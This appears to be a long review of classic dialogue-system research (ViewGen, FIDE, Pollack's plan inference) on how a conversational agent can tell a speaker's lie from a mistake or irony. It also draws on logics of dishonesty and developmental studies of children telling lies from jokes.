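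In the bottom row, the agent can sometimes learn from a lie. Suppose it doesn't know where Mark is, but it knows David thinks Mark is in. If David is in a position to know, his belief is good evidence that Mark is in, whatever David says. Lee and Wilks's acceptance operator makes this inference awkward because its only condition is that the other party is trustworthy. An agent that stops trusting David because he lies can no longer adopt the beliefs it knows he holds. With separate conditions for honesty and capability, the agent could reject David's statement but still adopt his belief about Mark.

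The table's last column is for an agent that does not know David's opinion. An agent might instead believe that David has none, perhaps because he has just arrived and has not seen Mark's desk. Isaac and Bridewell represent this with an operator for ignorance. If David then says "Mark isn't here", he may be guessing, or he may be trying to find out what the agent knows. He is neither reporting a false belief nor saying something he thinks is false.

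### When the agent assumes that David agrees with it

In the undecided cell, ViewGen's two default rules lead to opposite conclusions, and neither rule has priority. If the agent assumes that David believes what he said, it concludes that he is mistaken, but if it assumes that he shares its own belief, it concludes that he is lying. Whichever belief the agent adds to David's environment first then counts as evidence against the other.

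The agent's verdict could therefore depend on when it first considers what David thinks about Mark, even if nothing about David differs. If the agent has not yet considered this, David's remark puts P into an empty environment and he appears to be mistaken. If the agent considered it a minute earlier, while planning how to tell David that it would put the call through, it would have copied not(P) into his environment, and the same remark would make him look like a liar.

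Lee and Wilks describe the cases in a way that avoids this result. They apply the deception rule only when the hearer "explicitly believes" that the speaker holds the contrary belief, and they treat a hearer with only its own opinion of P as having no information about the speaker. This is right, but the program must be able to distinguish evidence about David's beliefs from an assumption that he shares its own.

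ViewGen's rules do not clearly make that distinction. Under the general rule, an agent that knows nothing about David's opinion would ascribe its own belief to him. The plan operator for default ascription has a stricter condition, which this agent does not meet, so it would not ascribe the belief and the cell would stay undecided.

The agent could also record where each belief came from. Truth-maintenance systems do this by storing the reasons for a belief, so that a program can withdraw it if those reasons fail. Ballim, Wilks and Barnden (1991), in *Belief Ascription, Metaphor, and Intensional Identification*, acknowledged that ViewGen faced the problems these systems address but did not yet deal with them. With such a record, the agent could withdraw a belief it had merely copied as soon as David said something different, and keep one it had based on his behaviour.

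However, the agent should not limit itself to opinions that David has stated. In one of Lee and Wilks's examples, the program tells a user that it has deleted a directory, and the user replies that a colleague will be happy. The program infers that the user expects the colleague to be unhappy, partly because it has just told the user about the deletion. This inference reasonably blocks the sincerity condition because it rests on something the user heard. The program would not have this reason if it had only assumed that the user shared its belief.

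Isaac and Bridewell's framework, FIDE, assumes agreement by default. As in ViewGen, the hearer's model of the speaker inherits the hearer's own beliefs unless something in that model contradicts them. In their example, Jones tells a colleague, Pratt, that Smith is going to be promoted, and Pratt replies that Smith got the job by flattering the boss. Jones thinks Smith earned the promotion, so if P is Pratt's claim, Jones believes not(P).

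FIDE can represent Pratt as lying without an entry for his belief about the promotion, because the model of Pratt inherits not(P) from Jones. To represent Pratt as sincere but mistaken, Jones must add P to Pratt's beliefs in the model, which blocks the inheritance. The beliefs in the model are therefore those of a liar unless Jones changes them.

In FIDE, a lie also requires an ulterior motive, a goal that the speaker ranks above saying only what he or she believes. If Pratt believes not(P) and has no such motive, the framework classifies his remark as a slip of the tongue. Isaac and Bridewell add that a hearer can often ignore the possibility of a slip, and the absence of a motive then implies a false belief. ViewGen's hearer infers a deceptive goal from the speaker's belief, whereas FIDE's hearer can also infer the belief from the presence or absence of a motive.

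FIDE represents only what Jones thinks of Pratt at a given moment. Isaac and Bridewell roughly outline how to get from the remark to that representation, but they say their outline falls well short of a computational procedure. The default is therefore a harmless way to save storage, but it would cause trouble if a designer added an inference rule that treated the inherited belief as evidence of what Pratt thinks.

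The assumption of agreement can provide evidence when the speaker was in a position to learn what the hearer knows. Ballim and colleagues describe a method that could take this into account. For atypical beliefs such as medical expertise, ViewGen stores an expression whose referent only a physician or a well-informed layperson can work out. Others can still accept the expression unevaluated, because in that form it is trivially true.

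The agent could store Mark's whereabouts in the same way and count anyone who has recently been near his desk as qualified. If David is at home, the agent would not assume he knows Mark is in, and his remark would stay in the undecided cell. If David is at the next desk, the agent would have some reason to assume he knows, and would be right to treat the remark as suspicious. This is still weaker evidence than hearing David speak to Mark, since David may have had his back turned when Mark returned from lunch.

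### Dishonesty as a state of the speaker

Sakama and colleagues define several kinds of dishonesty from the speaker's side, using a logic with three basic operators, for what a person believes, intends and communicates. Their main definitions are below, translated into the notation used here, with goals in place of intentions. R stands for "I saw Mark leave at noon".

| Kind of communication | What David says | What he believes | What he wants |
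|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional sincere communication | P | P | bel(Hearer, P) |
| Lie about truth | P | not(P) | bel(Hearer, P) |
| Lie about truthfulness | P | not(P) | bel(Hearer, bel(David, P)) |
| Bullshit | P | Neither P nor not(P) | No particular belief required |
| Withholding information | Does not say not(P) | not(P) | not(bel(Hearer, not(P))) |
| Half-truth | R, but not not(P) | R and not(P), and that R will lead the hearer to believe P | bel(Hearer, R) and bel(Hearer, P) |

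The first row matches ViewGen's preconditions for informing. The term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for statements made without concern for their truth. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends buying stocks without knowing whether this is a good strategy. For a half-truth, David must also think that the agent does not already believe P.

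A speaker who lies about truth wants the hearer to believe the statement, while one who lies about truthfulness wants the hearer to think the speaker believes it. Sakama and colleagues illustrate the second kind with an example from the philosopher James Mahon, in which a crime boss discovers that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss can't expect the man to believe this, but he can hope the man will think the boss does. In ViewGen's deception case, the dialogue agent ascribes both goals to David, deriving the first from its ordinary update rule and the second from its deception rule.

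Sometimes only one of these goals is plausible. If David knows that the agent has just seen Mark, he cannot expect it to believe that Mark is out. He might still want it to think that he believed Mark was out, perhaps to excuse himself for not passing on a message. ViewGen would interpret this case correctly only if the agent had evidence that blocked the ordinary goal as well.

David may also not care whether the agent believes P. Sakama and colleagues define a "lie with an objective", in which the speaker says something he thinks is false because he expects it to lead the hearer to some other conclusion. For instance, a woman who wants to end a sales call says she has something on the stove. She does not necessarily want the salesperson to believe she is cooking, only that she can't talk. If David's objective is to have the agent take a message, the agent might identify that goal correctly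 even if it wrongly thought he wanted it to believe P.

ViewGen's deception rule never applies to a half-truth, because a half-truth meets both preconditions of informing. To recognise the deception, the agent would have to work out which conclusion David expects it to draw and whether he believes that conclusion.

With a compound statement, the agent may know that David is lying without knowing which part is false. According to Sakama and colleagues, if someone combines a lie with a sincere statement, the whole statement is a lie, but someone who lies about the whole need not be lying about every part. In their example, a job applicant who can type but has no skill in technical writing claims to have both skills. The whole claim is a lie, although the applicant is not lying about typing.

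Sakama and colleagues prove that whenever a speaker communicates P and intends the hearer to believe it, exactly one of three descriptions applies: the speaker is sincere, is lying about truth, or is bullshitting with the intention of being believed. The proof relies on the fact that a consistent speaker must believe P, believe not(P), or believe neither. This explains why David's own belief about P matters so much in ViewGen. Once the agent has decided that he wants it to believe P, it only has to determine what he himself believes about P.

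A mistaken speaker counts as sincere, so a mistake is not one of the three. The logic describes the speaker's state of mind, which does not distinguish a sincere error from a sincere truth. Calling a statement a mistake, unlike calling it a lie, requires comparing the speaker's belief with the facts or with one's own view of them.

In this logic, anyone who lies also believes that they are lying. The definitions don't imply that the hearer believes this too, and Sakama and colleagues leave the detection of dishonest agents to future research. Even with a perfect definition of lying, the agent therefore couldn't tell whether David was lying or mistaken until it had some evidence of what he believed.

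They do suggest one way a speaker's past behaviour could be evidence. They recommend that dishonest agents prefer half-truths to withholding information, withholding to bullshit, and bullshit to lies. If David follows this order, catching him in a lie shows that he is willing to use the other three too, and an agent that had caught him lying before would have more reason to suspect a lie this time. Catching him in a half-truth would not show that he is willing to lie. But the order is a recommendation, not a finding about how people behave, so a clean record would not show that David is honest.

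## How can the agent explain a speaker's mistake?

If the agent already knows that David thinks Mark is out, it can use Lee and Wilks's method to classify David's remark as a mistake. The method doesn't explain why David is wrong, which the agent may need to know to reply well. "He came back at two" is a useful correction if David missed Mark's return. If David saw an empty chair and concluded that Mark had gone, "He's in the meeting room" is better. An explanation could also help when the agent doesn't already know what David thinks, because a mistake is more believable when there is an obvious way to make it.

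In *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors*, Pollack (1986) described how a program could find such explanations. Earlier systems had assumed that the speaker and the hearer hold the same beliefs about actions. James Allen's program, for instance, used the rule that a speaker who wants an action's precondition to hold plausibly wants the action performed. The rule doesn't specify who believes that it is a precondition. The speaker may have no such plan if only the hearer believes it, and if the speaker does believe it, the rule doesn't explain how the hearer knows this. Allen's program used a single set of operators for both parties, so it had no general way to recognise a plan based on a false belief about what an action does.

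### Plans as beliefs and intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman observed that "a plan" can mean either an abstract recipe for achieving something or a person's state of mind. Planning programs produce recipes, and a recipe that doesn't achieve its goal is useless. But a hearer wants to know what plan the speaker has in mind, and that plan may not work. Pollack gives the example of planning to find out how her friend Kathy is feeling by phoning the hospital. If the hospital has already discharged Kathy, the call will fail, but Pollack still has the plan because she believes it will work.

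On this view, having a plan means having certain beliefs and intentions. In Pollack's main example, a user of a computer mail system wants to stop Tom reading his mail file, and asks how to set the file's permissions to faculty-read only. Let Set stand for setting the permissions this way and Block for stopping Tom from reading the file. The user has this plan if all of the following are true:

- He believes that he can do both: bel(User, can(Set)) and bel(User, can(Block)).
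- He believes that by doing Set he will also do Block: bel(User, generates(Set, Block)).
- He intends to do Set and to do Block.
- He intends to do Block by doing Set.

The term "generates" comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. One act generates another if a person does the second by doing the first, without having to do anything else. Typing a delete command can generate deleting a message, which can generate tidying the mail file. Pollack's paper covers only "simple plans", in which each act generates the next. It leaves out plans in which one act prepares for another, such as selecting message 15 before typing the command that deletes it.

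A plan is invalid if any of its beliefs is false. In a conversation, though, the hearer can judge validity only by its own beliefs, so what matters is whether it rejects a belief that it has ascribed to the speaker. For example, the agent may hold both of these:

- bel(Hearer, bel(User, generates(Set, Block)))
- bel(Hearer, not(generates(Set, Block)))

This follows the same pattern as a mistaken belief about Mark's whereabouts, except that the mistake is about what an action will achieve. Pollack assumes that the hearer takes its own beliefs to be complete and correct. She considers this reasonable for a question-answering system, but says a more general conversational system would sometimes have to revise its own beliefs when it found a disagreement.

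### How the flaw affects the reply

A helpful reply depends on which of the user's beliefs the agent rejects. Pollack calls an act "unexecutable" if the agent thinks the user can't perform it, and a plan "ill-formed" if the agent thinks its acts won't fit together as the user expects.

| What the agent believes | Its judgement | A suitable reply, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| not(can(Set)) | Set is unexecutable | You can't set a file to faculty-read only, but you can keep Tom out by moving it into a password-protected subdirectory. |
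| not(can(Set)) and not(can(Block)) | Both acts are unexecutable | You can't do that, and you can't keep Tom out either. |
| not(generates(Set, Block)) | The plan is ill-formed | Here is the command, but it won't keep Tom out, because file permissions don't apply to the system manager. |
| not(can(Set)) and not(generates(Set, Block)) | Set is unexecutable and the plan is ill-formed | You can't do that, and it wouldn't keep Tom out if you could. |
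| No disagreement with the user | The plan is valid | Here is the command. |

A program that answered only the literal question would give the command whenever one existed. If the user's plan was ill-formed, he would then type the command and wrongly believe that his mail was private.

The agent must judge whether the user can set the permissions (Set), whether he can keep Tom out (Block), and whether Set generates Block. Seven of the eight combinations of yes-or-no answers are possible. The eighth is impossible because if the user can do Set, and Set generates Block, then he can also do Block.

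### Mistakes the agent cannot make sense of

Suppose someone says he wants to talk to Kathy, so he needs to find out how to stand on his head. Pollack suggests that a reasonable reply is "Huh?" She calls such a query "incoherent" because the hearer can't work out why the speaker thinks standing on his head will help him talk to Kathy. If he asks for the hospital's telephone number instead, a hearer who knows Kathy has gone home can tell him that calling the hospital won't work because she is no longer there.

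The definition of a plan given above does not separate these cases. The man evidently believes that standing on his head will help him talk to Kathy, and he intends to do it for that reason, so he has a plan. Since the hearer rejects one of the beliefs in that plan, it would count as ill-formed, just like the plan to call the hospital.

The file example can also become incoherent even if the user says the same thing. If the agent thinks the user doesn't know that the system manager can override file permissions, it can see why he expects the setting to keep Tom out. But suppose Tom is a faculty member and the agent believes the user knows this. Setting the file to faculty-read only would let Tom read it, so the agent can't see why the user expects the opposite.

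Pollack's solution is to require the hearer to ascribe a further belief that explains why the speaker thinks one act will generate the other. She calls the enlarged set of beliefs and intentions an "explanatory plan", or "eplan". The further belief has two parts, a general rule about types of action and a belief that the rule's condition will hold on this occasion. For the hospital call, they are:

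- **Rule:** calling a place puts the caller in touch with a person, provided that the person is there.
- **Condition:** Kathy will be at the hospital.

The hearer can now see that the caller has the rule right and the condition wrong. It has no similar belief to attribute to the man who wants to stand on his head. Pollack points out that one could invent a story that explains his query, such as Kathy hanging upside down in gravity boots. Whether a query is incoherent therefore depends on what the hearer knows, and a better-informed hearer might understand this one.

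### Generating plausible mistakes

The agent needs somewhere to get these explanatory beliefs, since the user hasn't stated them. Pollack's method starts from the agent's own knowledge. In the file example, the agent knows that restricting a file to a group keeps a person out under two conditions:

1. The person is not a member of the group.
2. The person is not the system manager.

The agent learns from the query that the user intends Set and intends Block. To connect these intentions, the agent can ascribe to the user its own rule and the belief that Tom meets both conditions. If Tom is in fact the system manager, the user understands file permissions but is wrong about Tom.

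Alternatively, the agent can ascribe to the user a version of its own rule with one condition missing. Pollack's model generates false beliefs about actions this way. If the agent drops the condition about the system manager, the user's rule becomes "restricting a file to a group keeps out everyone who isn't a member". The user may know that Tom is the system manager but not realise that it matters.

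| The user's rule | What he believes about Tom | What the reply should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the agent's | Tom is neither on the faculty nor the system manager | Tom is the system manager. |
| Lacks the system-manager condition | Tom is not on the faculty, but is the system manager | File permissions don't apply to the system manager. |
| Lacks the system-manager condition | Tom is neither on the faculty nor the system manager | Tom is the system manager, and file permissions don't apply to the system manager. |

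A rule with *n* conditions yields *n* variants of this kind, one for each thing a person could overlook. Pollack says designers could add rules for other variations and for misconceptions common in a particular field. As in ViewGen, the agent does not ascribe these beliefs to the user if it has contrary evidence about what the user believes.

That restriction matters because the agent could also drop the other condition. It would then infer that the user believes a faculty-read setting keeps out everyone, including the faculty, except the system manager. That belief would explain his query even if he knew that Tom was on the faculty, which is the case Pollack treats as incoherent. Her rule for dropping conditions does not exclude this explanation. The agent can reject it only if it has reason to think the user knows what "faculty-read" means, which seems a safe assumption about someone who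 used the phrase. An agent with less information about its users would find an explanation for almost any error.

Pollack implemented the model in SPIRIT ("System for Plan Inference that Reasons about Invalidities Too"). The system, described in her doctoral thesis, *Inferring Domain Plans In Question-Answering*, reasoned about users' questions on computer mail. It was a small demonstration system that handled only a few key examples. It also couldn't determine which parts of an answer were relevant, so it always gave the fullest answer it could.

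### When the mistake could be a lie

Pollack modelled cooperative answers to questions from users who have no reason to pretend, and she did not discuss deception. But one can extend her idea to a speaker like David by asking whether the agent can trace his apparent error to a false belief he might plausibly hold.

Suppose the agent knows that Mark left at noon and came back at two, and that someone who has left is out unless he has returned. It can ascribe this rule to David, along with the false belief that Mark hasn't returned. Or suppose Mark's chair is empty because he is in the meeting room. The agent can then suppose that David inferred from the empty chair that Mark was out, and overlooked the possibility of a meeting. In both cases the agent can explain how David could have made the error, which gives it some reason to favour a mistake over a lie when it doesn't know what David thinks.

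If David sits opposite Mark and was talking to him a moment ago, the agent may find no such explanation. This shows only that the agent's understanding of the situation is incomplete. David may be talking about a different Mark, or Mark may have just slipped out by another door. The agent could treat its failure as evidence of a lie only if it had considered nearly every way of being wrong about Mark, and a program with a handful of rules can't assume it has. Pollack's "Huh?" is a better response here than an accusation. The agent could ask, "Which Mark do you mean?"

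A traceable error is also fairly easy to fake. Pollack requires the hearer to base the explanatory belief on something other than the query, but that basis can be general knowledge, which a liar usually shares. David knows as well as the agent does that people miss each other's return from lunch, so he can choose a lie that would pass for an oversight. He can even supply the explanation by adding "I saw him leave at noon." If the agent then replies that Mark came back at two, David can say "Oh, I must have missed him." The explanation is better evidence of a mistake if the agent can confirm part of it independently, for example if it knows that David has been in another building since one o'clock.

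### Preferring one explanation to another

The agent may now have several candidate sets of beliefs to ascribe to David, and needs a reason to choose one. *Ascribing Plans to Agents* (Konolige and Pollack, 1989) treats plan recognition as a process of argument. Its system builds arguments for ascribing particular beliefs and intentions, any of which may later turn out to be wrong, and can represent explicit reasons for preferring one candidate to another. Unlike earlier formal theories of plan recognition, it does not need to assume that the speaker's plan is correct from the hearer's point of view.

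*Arguing About Plans* (Ferguson and Allen, 1994) gives a simple account of how this general kind of reasoning can work. An argument consists of steps, each with premises that support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Two steps conflict if their conclusions are inconsistent. The argument with the more specific premises then wins, where premises are more specific if they imply the other argument's premises but are not implied by them. In the paper's example, two people want to send medical supplies on a train that arrives at five o'clock, to meet a ship that leaves between four and six. One person argues that the supplies will miss the ship if it leaves at four, and the other argues that they will catch it if it leaves at six. Neither argument has more specific premises, so neither wins.

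They also allow arguments that ignore some or all of an action's preconditions. Such an argument is weak, and a more specific one that includes the missing precondition can defeat it. This is a natural way to represent a plan like that of Pollack's user, who has a reason to expect his plan to work but has overlooked the system manager.

One can apply the same test to David, although Ferguson and Allen were writing about people who plan together. It doesn't settle the conflict between ViewGen's two defaults, because the premises "David said that Mark is out" and "Mark is in" don't imply each other. If the agent also heard David talking to Mark a minute earlier, it has a more specific argument:

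- David said that Mark is out, but he was talking to Mark a minute ago, so he doesn't believe what he said.

This defeats the argument that David believes what he said. If the agent then learns that Mark ended that conversation by saying he was going home, it can build an even more specific argument that David was sincere. Unlike ViewGen's published rules, this method lets later information override outdated evidence.

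However, specificity measures how much information an argument takes into account, regardless of whether the agent observed that information or David supplied it. If the agent accepts David's report that Mark said he was going home, a liar can win the comparison just by adding detail. Ferguson and Allen mention that other researchers also compare arguments by their evidence and directness, and an agent that suspected David would need a test of that kind.

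## How can the agent rule out both deception and mistake?

Instead of lying or being mistaken, David may be joking about how loudly Mark is shouting. ViewGen's deception rule would treat the joke as a lie, because David doesn't believe what he said.

The philosopher H. Paul Grice explained remarks like this in 1975. He proposed that people in conversation expect one another to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. When a speaker openly disregards, or "flouts", one of these expectations, the hearer looks for another meaning. Lee and Wilks objected in *Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature* that such accounts don't distinguish a speaker who flouts the expectation of truthfulness from one who is lying or mistaken.

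In their solution, a speaker who wants to convey more than the literal words needs the hearer to notice the attempt. The speaker can count on this only if the hearer can rule out a lie and a mistake, so the hearer can look for the beliefs that would rule them out.

### Two beliefs that exclude a lie and a mistake

A mistaken speaker believes P. The agent can exclude a mistake if it has evidence that David believes the opposite:

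bel(Hearer, bel(David, not(P)))

The agent also starts with this belief in the standard deception case, so David may still be lying. To exclude a lie, the agent has to consider what David expects to happen. His lie can work only if the agent comes to think that he believes P. If he thinks the agent already has good evidence that he believes not(P), he can't expect that. The agent therefore needs a second belief:

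bel(Hearer, bel(David, bel(Hearer, bel(David, not(P)))))

In other words, the agent believes David knows that the agent knows what he really thinks. If the innermost belief were P instead of not(P), the agent would think David believes it has taken him at his word.

Lee and Wilks appear to reverse the condition when they state what an undetected deceiver "must" believe. Their argument works if "must" is changed to "must not". A speaker who hopes to deceive must not believe that the hearer already knows his real opinion, since that belief would make the lie pointless.

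The agent needs both beliefs, because the longer one doesn't imply the shorter. David might think that Mark is out and also think the agent has the wrong idea about his opinion. He could then be mistaken about Mark even though the longer formula is true.

Small differences in the evidence can change the reading:

| What the agent has observed | What it can conclude about David | Reading |
|---|---|---|
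| It hears Mark on another line, while David is calling from home | Nothing about his opinion | Undecided |
| It hears David ask Mark to keep his voice down, while David thinks his microphone is off | He believes not(P), and doesn't realise that the agent knows this | Deception attempt |
| Mark's shouting interrupts the call, and David apologises for the noise | He believes not(P), and realises that the agent knows this | Implicature |

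The evidence must also be current. Suppose David says "He's here, I'll get him", puts the telephone down, and returns a minute later to say "Mark isn't here." The agent has evidence that David believed Mark was in, and David knows the agent has it because he supplied it. But David is probably reporting what he found when he looked, though he might be lying about it. The two beliefs rule out these readings only if they are about what David believes at the time he speaks. Mark's shouting is better evidence because David and the agent can both still hear it.

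Katsos and Kissine (2025) describe the same nested belief in their discussion of sarcasm in *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations ...*. A speaker says "Nice T-shirt" to a hearer who is sure the speaker dislikes it. The remark could be a compassionate lie. To take it as sarcasm, the hearer has to recognize that the speaker knows the hearer knows the speaker doesn't think the T-shirt is nice.

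Is the fourth level necessary? A simpler test would ask only whether David knows that the agent knows Mark is in:

bel(Hearer, bel(David, bel(Hearer, not(P))))

This excludes an ordinary lie, since David can't expect the agent to believe P, but it doesn't exclude a lie about truthfulness. In Sakama and colleagues' example, the crime boss only wants the undercover agent to think he is sincere, and the simpler test would class his remark as an implicature. Testing for the four-level belief prevents this error, because the boss thinks his real opinion is still secret.

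The four levels needed for a casual joke are consistent with Sperber's (1994) argument, in *Understanding verbal understanding*, that hearers must be capable of at least fourth-order attributions of a speaker's intentions to have full communicative competence. He added that people need not be conscious of this complexity. Lee's study of cooperative dialogues, however, found no exchange that needed more than two levels.

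### Simon's remark about the subdirectory

Lee and Wilks apply their method to an exchange about a different David, who isn't part of the conversation. The System says "I just deleted the subdirectory", and Simon replies "David will be happy." They describe the reply as probably false, and say that it could be ironic, deceptive or mistaken depending on how cooperative the dialogue is. Let P now stand for "David will be happy", and suppose that David needed the files. ViewGen's rules then give the following interpretation:

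1. The System tries to ascribe to Simon the first condition of informing, bel(Simon, P). It has just told him about the deletion and thinks he expects this to upset David. This evidence blocks the ascription and excludes a mistake.
2. The second condition is goal(Simon, bel(System, P)). Nothing has blocked this yet. If the System ascribed it now, Simon would look like a liar.
3. The System simulates Simon's reasoning to find out whether he could expect to deceive it. Simon knows that the System told him about the deletion, so he can work out that it expects him to foresee David's reaction. This gives bel(Simon, bel(System, bel(Simon, not(P)))), and because the System believes this about Simon, it now has the four-level belief.
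4. Still in the simulation, Simon predicts how the System will respond to his words. It won't think that he believes P, and so it won't accept P from him. He has no workable plan to deceive it.
5. The System therefore doesn't ascribe to Simon the goal of making it believe P.

In rejecting both conditions of informing, the System has attributed to Simon the belief that David will be unhappy. Simon could foresee that it would do this. Lee and Wilks argue that the speaker can rely on the hearer to make these attributions, and can therefore use them to communicate. The ironic meaning, that David will be unhappy, is one of the beliefs the System needed to eliminate the other readings.

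A small change in what Simon knows would change the result. If the System thought he didn't know whose files they were, nothing would block the first ascription, and he would seem to be mistaken. If Simon knew they were David's but believed that the System didn't know this, he could expect it to take his word for David's reaction. He might then be lying to stop it from restoring the files.

### What remains after the elimination

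Lee and Wilks acknowledge that they define implicature only by what it is not. Their argument shows that Simon's remark is neither an ordinary lie nor a mistake, but this doesn't prove that he is implying something, because there are other possibilities.

A bald-faced lie is one that the speaker knows won't fool anybody. If a lie doesn't require an intent to deceive, one example is a frightened witness who denies seeing a crime that everyone in court knows he saw. The court believes that he saw it, and he knows this, so he meets both of Lee and Wilks's conditions. But he isn't being ironic. He wants the court to record his denial, and he doesn't want the judge to take it as an admission that he saw the crime.

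The same thing could happen on the telephone. Suppose Mark is shouting in the background and David's manager has told David to say that Mark is out. David says "Mark isn't here" in a flat voice, knowing that the agent can hear Mark. Both conditions hold, but the sensible response is to take a message.

The agent could try to separate these cases by asking what David's plan requires. If David is being ironic, he needs the agent to notice that he doesn't mean what he says, or it will miss his complaint. If he is following orders, he only needs to say the words and get the agent to stop asking for Mark. ViewGen already looks for goals that an utterance could serve, so it could in principle make this comparison, provided that one of its stereotypes includes the right goal.

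Ruling out deception and mistake also doesn't explain why a speaker would make an ironic remark. In David's case, the agent would conclude only that Mark is here, which it already knew. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023), in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, argue that irony typically expresses a derogatory attitude toward the statement, and that understanding irony depends on recognising this attitude. An agent that concluded only that Mark is here might miss David's attitude and offer to put the call through.

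Akira Utsumi's theory of irony supplies some of what is missing. Utsumi (2000), in *Verbal irony as implicit display of ironic environment*, set out to explain how irony differs from other speech, and began with the situation that gives rise to it. An "ironic environment" has three parts:

- The speaker had an expectation.
- The facts did not meet it.
- The speaker has a negative attitude toward the difference.

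An ironic utterance displays this environment implicitly by alluding to the expectation, being noticeably insincere, and expressing the attitude indirectly. David expected to work in peace, but Mark is shouting, and David is annoyed. "Mark isn't here" describes the office David would like to have. Simon presumably expected the System to leave David's files alone, so his remark criticizes the System as well as making a prediction about David.

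Utsumi treats irony as a matter of degree, whereas Lee and Wilks's conditions have no such scale. He compares each utterance with a prototype. *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* (2020) summarises his theory as predicting that listeners will find an utterance more sarcastic the more fully it displays the ironic environment. The witness's denial would score low because it doesn't allude to a disappointed expectation.

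But Utsumi's conditions don't exclude a lie. David may be annoyed at the noise and also want the agent to believe that Mark is out, so that nobody else rings him. All three parts of the ironic environment would be present. To decide whether David is joking, the agent would still need to know whether he expects it to realize that he doesn't mean what he says. The two theories therefore work better together, because Lee and Wilks's conditions can exclude an ordinary lie, and Utsumi's can indicate whether the remark is ironic instead and what the irony is about.

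Lee and Wilks's method misses irony when the speaker believes the literal words. For example, David might say "I do like a colleague who keeps his voice down" while Mark bellows behind him. David does like quiet colleagues, and the agent can easily ascribe that belief to him, so it has no reason to look further. Dynel (2017) calls this "verisimilar irony" and argues that it takes fewer forms than other researchers had suggested, and that some of their examples aren't irony.

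### Deceiving a hearer who uses the test

A speaker can also deceive by telling the truth to someone who will not believe it, which is called a double bluff. Prodan, Ding and Visu-Petra (2024) studied children aged 8 to 10 who hid a coin from an opponent in a guessing game. A player who always lies about where the coin is becomes predictable, so alternating between lies and the truth can work better.

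In conversation, a speaker can do something similar by making the truth sound like a joke. Suppose Mark has gone to a job interview and David is covering for him. The agent thinks that Mark is at his desk and that David can see him. When it asks what Mark is doing, David laughs and says "He's at a job interview." David believes this statement, P, but wants the agent to believe not(P).

The agent believes that David believes not(P), and that he knows it believes this. It concludes that he is joking and continues to think that Mark is at his desk, as David hoped. The agent is right about what David thinks it believes, but wrong that he believes not(P), and the method cannot detect this error. The method can rule out that David wants the agent to accept his literal words, but it cannot rule out that he is deceiving the agent through the meaning he leads it to infer.

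An agent can also take a lie for irony if it assumes too much shared knowledge. In the case where David thinks his microphone is off, he believes the agent can't hear Mark. If the agent assumes David knows it can hear Mark, it will take his remark as a joke. It will still be right about where Mark is, but it will keep trusting David. If it answers "Yes, he does sound absent", it will also reveal to David that his lie has failed.

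ViewGen's default ascription would make this error more likely. The agent believes that David thinks Mark is in. By default it assumes that others share its beliefs, so it may suppose that David thinks the agent knows his opinion, which is the four-level belief. If the agent could obtain that belief this way, it would mistake every lie it detected for irony.

Lee and Wilks avoid this in their standard deception case by having the agent assume that David expects to succeed. To find irony, the agent must drop that assumption, but it should do so only when it has positive evidence that David knows what the agent knows, such as his apology for the noise. Most people know the shape of the Earth, but they usually don't know a person's private opinion or how many fillings that person has, so the agent shouldn't assume that David expects others to know such an opinion.

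### Do people use these beliefs?

Psychologists have tested whether people use what a speaker thinks the listener knows to tell lies from jokes. Sullivan, Winner and Hopfield developed a task for children in 1995. *Can Adolescents With Williams Syndrome Tell the Difference Between Lies and Jokes?* (Sullivan, Winner and Tager-Flusberg, 2003) used a version of it with 39 children and adolescents. Sixteen had Williams syndrome and 11 had Prader–Willi syndrome, both rare genetic disorders, and 12 had an intellectual disability of unknown cause.

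Each participant heard four stories in which a child hasn't done a chore, an adult knows this, and the child claims to have done it well. In two stories the child doesn't know that the adult knows, and is lying. In the other two the child knows that the adult knows, and is joking. The experimenters read the final remark in a neutral tone so that only the story could distinguish a lie from a joke. They then asked what the child in the story knew about the adult's knowledge, and whether the child was "lying or just kidding".

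Twenty-two of the 39 participants passed the question about knowledge, but only four classified all the stories correctly. The usual error was to call a joke a lie, and many participants justified this by pointing out that the child hadn't done the chore. All four who classified every story correctly also passed the question about knowledge. This is weak evidence that the two abilities are related, because with only four people it would happen about one time in ten even if they weren't.

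Sullivan and colleagues found stronger evidence in earlier research on normally developing children, including the 1995 study and Winner and Leekam's 1991 study. Several studies had found a strong association between understanding the relevant mental states and telling lies from jokes. In most of them, children understood the mental states about two years before they could tell lies from jokes, which suggests that this understanding is necessary but not sufficient. Unlike the children, adults with damage to the right hemisphere of the brain called lies jokes as often as they called jokes lies.

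In these tasks, a participant only has to represent what the child thinks the adult knows about the chore, which corresponds to the simpler three-level test rather than the full four-level belief. That is enough because the child obviously knows whether they did the chore, so the adult can't doubt what the child really believes. The same is true of a longer task by Winner and colleagues that *Studying Irony Detection Beyond Ironic Criticism* describes. In its eight lie stories and seven irony stories, someone sees a person break a rule. The person is lying if they don't know they were seen, and joking if they do.

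Aguert (2023) tested shared knowledge more directly in *How children tell a (prosocial) lie from an (ironic) joke*, asking 7-year-olds and adults to interpret false remarks that could be either irony or kind lies. Sometimes only the speaker knew the remark was false, and sometimes both parties did. When both knew, children and adults were less likely to think the speaker was lying and more likely to think the remark was ironic.

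When people miss the irony in a remark, their conclusion about the speaker depends partly on the question they are asked. If they must choose between "lying" and "just kidding", they can't answer that the speaker meant it. Zhao, Jiang and Gai (2026), in *The Development of Mandarin-Speaking Children's Comprehension of Irony*, instead asked 168 children aged 6 to 10 whether a speaker was satisfied, whether she was praising or criticising, and why she said it. In their irony stories, a boy adds a block to a girl's toy house, the house collapses, and she either tells him "You did a great job" or thanks him.

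Six-year-olds recognised that a sarcastic speaker was both dissatisfied and critical in 40.4% of their classifiable responses, compared with 83.3% for 10-year-olds. Children who missed both usually took the remark as sincere. One 6-year-old said the girl in the story had wanted the house knocked down. Others saw that she was unhappy but thought she was hiding it to keep a friend. By contrast, 43 of the 48 youngest children understood a separate story about deception. Earlier studies differed on which error was most common. In one, about 72% of children's responses to sarcasm treated it as deceptive, while in another, only 22% of the responses that missed the sarcasm did so.

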